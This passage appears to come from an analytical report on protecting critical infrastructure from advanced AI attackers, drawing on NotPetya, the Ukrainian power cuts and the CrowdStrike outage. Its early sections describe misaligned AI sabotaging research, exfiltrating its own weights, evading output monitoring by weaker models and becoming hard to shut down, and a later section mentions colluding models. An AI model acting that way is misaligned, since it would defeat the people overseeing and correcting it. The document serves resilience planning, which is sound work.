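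Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to provide much of the protection, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

Other specialists are also at an early stage. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a group of more than 20 experts ranked research on AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them fifth for cost-effectiveness. The proposed work is to develop threat models and tests, which suggests that defenders are still working out what to expect. (Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such tests, as they disclose.)

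### Whether an insider is easier to contain

An optimist can reply that a hostile AI on the company's own computers is in a much weaker position than a foreign state, because the company can do things to it that no government can do to an enemy's hackers. The company knows which machines the AI runs on, can record everything it writes and can switch it off. The company can also test a copy, restore an older version or ask the same question many times to look for inconsistencies.

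The size of the weights also hinders an AI trying to escape, which has to get terabytes past the same limit that stops a thief, unless a smaller version of itself would do or it can persuade somebody to carry out a disk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a few known data centres so that inspectors could monitor all use of the model. One of the SL5 Task Force's aims is to contain a loss of control and so buy time for alignment research, according to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* page.

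This reply is strong when the AI's owners already distrust it. They could keep it on an isolated network, give it narrow tasks and treat its answers as possible attacks. Isolation has limits, as the experiments with heat and radio waves showed, but escaping through such a channel would be far harder than escaping over an ordinary internet connection.

The reply is weaker for an AI in normal use. If 300,000 copies each wrote one page a minute, they would produce 432 million pages a day, and checking them all would take about a million people reading 400 pages each a day. The company would need other AIs to do most of the checking. It could use weaker models that it has better reason to trust, but they might miss an attack hidden by a cleverer system, even with a complete record of its output.

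Containment also removes much of the AI's value. Companies build advanced models to write software, run experiments and deal with customers, and each of these jobs gives the model a way to affect the outside world. A company that restricts its model more tightly than its competitors loses business to guard against a danger it may not yet see. RAND's experts argued most about the high-level measures that would reduce productivity the most, even when the only threat they considered was human thieves.

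A developer gradually loses the option to switch the AI off as other people start to depend on it. The developer can shut down its own data centre, perhaps at great expense. But if hospitals use the same model to schedule operations, manage drug supplies and defend their networks, a sudden shutdown could harm patients, and managers would have good reason to argue against it even if the developer suspected something was wrong.

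## NotPetya, the Ukrainian power cuts and the size of the damage

If a superintelligent attacker will sometimes get in, people's safety depends on how much it can disable at once, for how long, and how well the country can manage in the meantime. When a hospital loses its AI, or all its computers, for example, the harm to patients depends on what the staff can do without them and how soon they get them back. Russian attacks on Ukraine between 2015 and 2017, and an accident at a security company in 2024, provide some real figures.

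### An attack through tax software

On 27 June 2017 a program now known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It was a supply-chain attack. Ukraine's government required businesses to report their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc, and the attackers had planted a backdoor in it. Any multinational with a Ukrainian branch could therefore have the attackers' code inside its own network. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, describe how NotPetya spread from there:

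1. It broke into Windows computers that lacked a recent fix. For this it used EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April.
2. It searched each computer's memory for administrators' passwords.
3. It used those passwords to enter other computers, including fully patched ones.

NotPetya then encrypted the computers and demanded a ransom, but its makers had kept no record of the keys, so paying was useless. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw before the attack, but many firms were slow to install it. A single unpatched machine could expose all the patched ones around it.

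Crosignani and colleagues found eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that reported losses. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million and for a time couldn't fill orders for some vaccines. FedEx lost $400 million, and six weeks later its European subsidiary was still doing some of its work by hand. The advertising group WPP lost only $15 million, because its systems weren't fully integrated. The eight lost about $1.8 billion between them. Their customers lost another $7.3 billion, and those with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

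Saïd Business School's *Three steps businesses can take to boost their resilience to cyberattack* puts NotPetya's total damage at more than $10 billion. Some of the harm had little to do with money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania with two hospitals, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. The department charged officers of a single Russian military intelligence unit with both NotPetya and the Ukrainian power cuts, but no court has tested the charges.

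### How Maersk recovered

The Danish shipping company Maersk lost nearly all its Windows computers. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that NotPetya crippled the network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour. Adam Banks, who led the response, ordered a complete shutdown, but that took six to eight hours. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

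The most serious loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records who may log in to what. The intruder in the invented hospital attack took over a server of this kind. Maersk had many copies, but NotPetya destroyed the ones that were online. One copy in Lagos, Nigeria, survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Maersk sent its company jet to collect the drive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025) reports that Banks thinks it saved up to four weeks.

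Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines and storage network also survived, so it still had backups of its data, although the index to them was on an infected server. Banks chose to rebuild the Windows computers from a clean copy rather than repair them. Crosignani and colleagues report that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. During that time its volume fell by only 20%, because staff handled the rest manually, with paper documents at some ports. Full recovery took three months.

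It also had a lot of help. Banks said that Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people and that other companies lent him engineers. Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* mentions a team of just over 130, so his figure may include people who helped only briefly or remotely. Microsoft's chief executive told Banks that someone else had already made a similar call that day.

### Two power cuts

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had studied the companies' networks for about six months, then struck all three within 30 minutes, according to Hunton, a law firm that summarised an industry report. They also planned to slow the repairs. Defense Daily reports that they damaged the control computers and flooded the call centres so that customers couldn't report the failure.

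The companies sent staff to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. Everyone had power again within three to six hours, although the control system was still infected. SANS, which trains security specialists and helped to investigate, praised the operators but warned that more automated utilities might not be able to restore large areas this way.

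The attack of 17 December 2016 affected a single transmission substation near Kyiv. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university course notes, says that it cut the city's power consumption by about a fifth for an hour. This time the attackers used malware, known as CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer, that could operate the equipment largely by itself. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the malware as a framework that attackers could reuse against other countries' grids.

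The second power cut was shorter, but the attackers may have intended much more damage. The malware opened the circuit breakers and wiped files to slow the recovery. It also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous, but failed. Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, concluded that the power cut was only the first step. If operators had restored the power by hand, as they did in 2015, they might have sent current through unprotected equipment and damaged it. Replacing a large transformer can take many months, compared with minutes to close a breaker again.

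### A faulty update

CrowdStrike's software protects computers in thousands of large organisations. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of those in use (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). The crashes still grounded planes and closed businesses, because the machines belonged to organisations that many others depend on.

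*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (Parametrix, 2024) estimates the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Every airline among them was affected, losing $143 million on average, compared with $6 million for a manufacturer. Neowin reports that Parametrix's chief executive put worldwide losses at up to $15 billion. If these estimates are roughly right, the accident cost about as much as NotPetya, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes.

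ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running again by 24 July. The update had left the data on the computers intact, and CrowdStrike helped its customers repair the machines. An attacker who controlled the same update system could have erased the data and offered no help.

The table compares how long these recoveries took.

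| Event | What stopped | Main recovery | Later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts, 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | 3–6 hours | Limited operation more than two months later |
| Power cut, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption | About an hour | No figure |
| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | Nearly all Windows computers | Ten days | Full recovery after three months |
| NotPetya at Heritage Valley, 2017 | Medical and office systems | About a week for medical systems | Almost a month for office systems |
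| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | 97% of installations within five days | No figure |

People can often restore an essential service much faster than the software that normally runs it. In Ukraine, the power came back long before the power companies' computers were working again, and NDTV reported that the companies were operating in a limited way in early 2016. Maersk's ships kept moving while its network was down.

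### Whether recovery would work against a worse attacker

None of these attackers was trying to disable the whole world. NotPetya's makers targeted Ukraine, and the damage elsewhere seems to have been a side effect. A superintelligent adversary could strike many countries at once, prepare for their attempts to recover, and follow up with robots or drones.

Outside help would run short first. Maersk could borrow thousands of people because most companies didn't need them. Suppose 1,000 essential organisations lose their networks on the same day, each takes ten days to rebuild, and there are enough specialists to work on 50 at a time. The last organisations would be rebuilt after 200 days, and the average one after 105. AI could do much of this work faster if people still had an AI they trusted.

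Surviving copies would also be less reliable. Maersk's copy in Lagos survived by chance, and an attacker that planned ahead would look for every copy it could reach. It could not reach an offline backup, but if it had been in the network for six months, as in Ukraine, it might already have put its own software into the backup. Restoring everything would then let the attacker back in. Organisations can reduce this danger by restoring only the data from the backup and reinstalling programs from originals they have checked. This is slower, and the originals must be free of backdoors and of any flaw the attacker used before.

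Manual control has a similar weakness. If Slowik is right about 2016, the attackers had already tried to set up the grid so that operators would damage it by restoring power. Operators can check the relays first, but this prolongs the blackout. An attacker that still has access to the network can also strike again whenever the operators return to automatic control, so the operators might have to run the grid by hand for months.

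Having different kinds of equipment protected Maersk because NotPetya ran only on Windows. A superintelligence could write a separate attack for every system, but variety still helps if some of those attacks fail. If ten regional grids use different software and the attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting into each, its chance of getting into all ten is one in ten billion, compared with 10% if they all use the same software. With a 90% chance per grid, the attacker would still get into all ten different systems about 35% of the time.

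Physical force would be the hardest to recover from, because repair crews have to reach the substations and armed drones could stop them without any further hacking. An attacker without an army, however, has to do its work before the power comes back. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Russia's cyberattacks rallied Ukrainians rather than wearing them down, and that bombing civilian infrastructure has a long record of failing to make societies submit. This is somewhat reassuring if the attacker needs people to surrender, but less so if it can replace them or, as in AI 2027, already controls the army.

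One failure can also prolong another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work. NotPetya's effects spread less far through the economy. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among firms that bought from the affected customers, but the affected customers had got through the crisis partly by drawing on bank credit. An attacker that also disabled the banks would cut off that credit. MBA Newslink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System 'Pre-Mortem' Cyber Risk* describes a model in which the failure of any one of the five most active American banks affects 38% of the payments network on average.

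### What resilience costs

Andrew Powell, another former security chief at Maersk, thinks hardly any company can stop a state cyberweapon aimed at it. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk CISO Outlines Lessons Learned From NotPetya Attack* that companies should assume a breach will happen and be ready to manage it. This is a second way to protect society, and it doesn't require finding every flaw. It would mainly help meet the weaker standards, under which attackers sometimes get in but can't disable enough at once to take control.

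The measures are familiar, and each has a price:

- **Offline backups** need extra storage and people to test them. They also miss whatever has changed since the last copy.
- **Manual fallback** needs working controls and people trained to use them.
- **Varied suppliers** mean more systems to buy, learn and patch, and a higher chance that at least one of them has an open flaw.
- **Rehearsals** interrupt normal work, and a realistic one can itself cause an accident.

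The number of staff needed for manual fallback is easy to underestimate. One of the Ukrainian companies lost 30 substations, which served 80,000 customers. Staffing each substation with two people in three shifts would take 180 people a day. At the same ratio, a country with 20 million customers would need 45,000. That is probably too high, because large substations serve more customers and not every substation needs constant staffing, but few utilities employ that many spare operators.

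Companies also have a financial reason to spend too little on preparation. The eight firms that NotPetya hit directly bore only about a fifth of the combined loss, and their customers bore the rest. Some customers later dropped the affected suppliers, which punishes poor preparation somewhat. But a company deciding whether to pay for a second network will mostly count its own losses, so governments may have to require the spending or pay for it.

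There is little recent evidence about how well prepared anyone is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call efforts to build resilience against AI uneven and largely untested. They consider plans for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature, but found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related threats. They cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries, which measured perceptions of preparedness for attacks on critical infrastructure and found that they varied widely between regions. It would be more useful to know how many hospitals and power companies had rebuilt their main systems from offline copies in the past year, and how long it took.

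Public funding for resilience has so far been modest. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £4 million in total for projects that protect societal systems, according to Bengio and colleagues, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger but covers several causes besides resilience.

### What automation does to manual control

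SANS's warning about automated utilities is plausible, but it concerned a situation that hadn't yet occurred. The evidence since then is mixed. NotPetya hit highly computerised companies, yet Maersk still handled about 80% of its normal volume. FedEx's subsidiary did worse, and its customers were still reporting delays after six weeks. Both companies could rely on employees who knew how the business worked. A company whose AI has run its logistics for ten years may still have the paper forms but no employees who know how to use them.

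Automation doesn't have to have this effect. Lohn (2025) points out in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that equipment with its own AI may no longer need an internet connection. A substation that can balance its own load would keep working when the control centre fails, perhaps better than a tired crew could run it. This helps only if an attacker can't corrupt the AI before installation or through an update.

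The main danger is removing both the manual controls and the skills to use them, usually because keeping them seems wasteful. Lohn recommends that buyers of critical systems insist on manual modes and that operators stay able to use them. He also wants managers to practise for a sudden flood of AI-discovered flaws by deciding which critical systems to switch off until a fix exists. A utility could test its manual controls and staff by running one district by hand for a day each year. If it can't do that in calm weather with the phones working, it probably couldn't during an attack.

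### One AI for every defender

The CrowdStrike failure spread widely because many organisations had given the same program deep access to their computers. A defensive AI would need at least as much access to find flaws, install fixes and shut out intruders within seconds. If most of the world used one model, a bad update could stop all its customers' computers at once. An attacker that found a weakness in the model's judgement could also use it against every customer on the same day.

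Lohn warns that relying on a few AI providers could cause the same failures in many systems, and that an AI with access to all the controls of an industrial plant would be an unusually valuable target. Parametrix's figures on the CrowdStrike outage offer modest support for using a variety of providers. In *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), Parametrix reports that the software and IT sector suffered less than most, and suggests that insurers can spread their risk by covering industries that rely on different providers.

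The argument for using a single model is that it might be the best one. A small hospital is probably safer with the strongest available defender than with a mediocre one chosen for variety. The calculation is different for a whole society. Suppose the best model has a 1% chance each year of failing in a way that exposes all its users to attack. If everyone uses it, the chance of a universal failure is 1% a year, or almost 10% over a decade. If society is instead divided among three models that fail independently, each five times as likely to fail as the best one, at least one fails in about 14% of years, but all three fail in the same year only about once in 8,000 years. Variety therefore causes more local disasters but far fewer universal ones, which is better if the worst outcome is permanent loss of control.

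This holds only if the models fail independently, and Demski's point about similar training suggests that three brands could share a blind spot. Three misaligned models that colluded would give almost no protection. Defenders can get some independence from safeguards that aren't AI models, such as an offline backup, a mechanical limit on a pump or a manual switch.

Organisations can also limit the damage from a shared model without giving it up. They can try each update on a few machines first, and keep the tools for rebuilding a network outside the defensive AI's control so that an attacker who takes over the AI doesn't also control the recovery. They can also practise switching the AI off, because a hospital that has never run without it doesn't know whether its scanners, records and door locks will still work when somebody has to shut it down.
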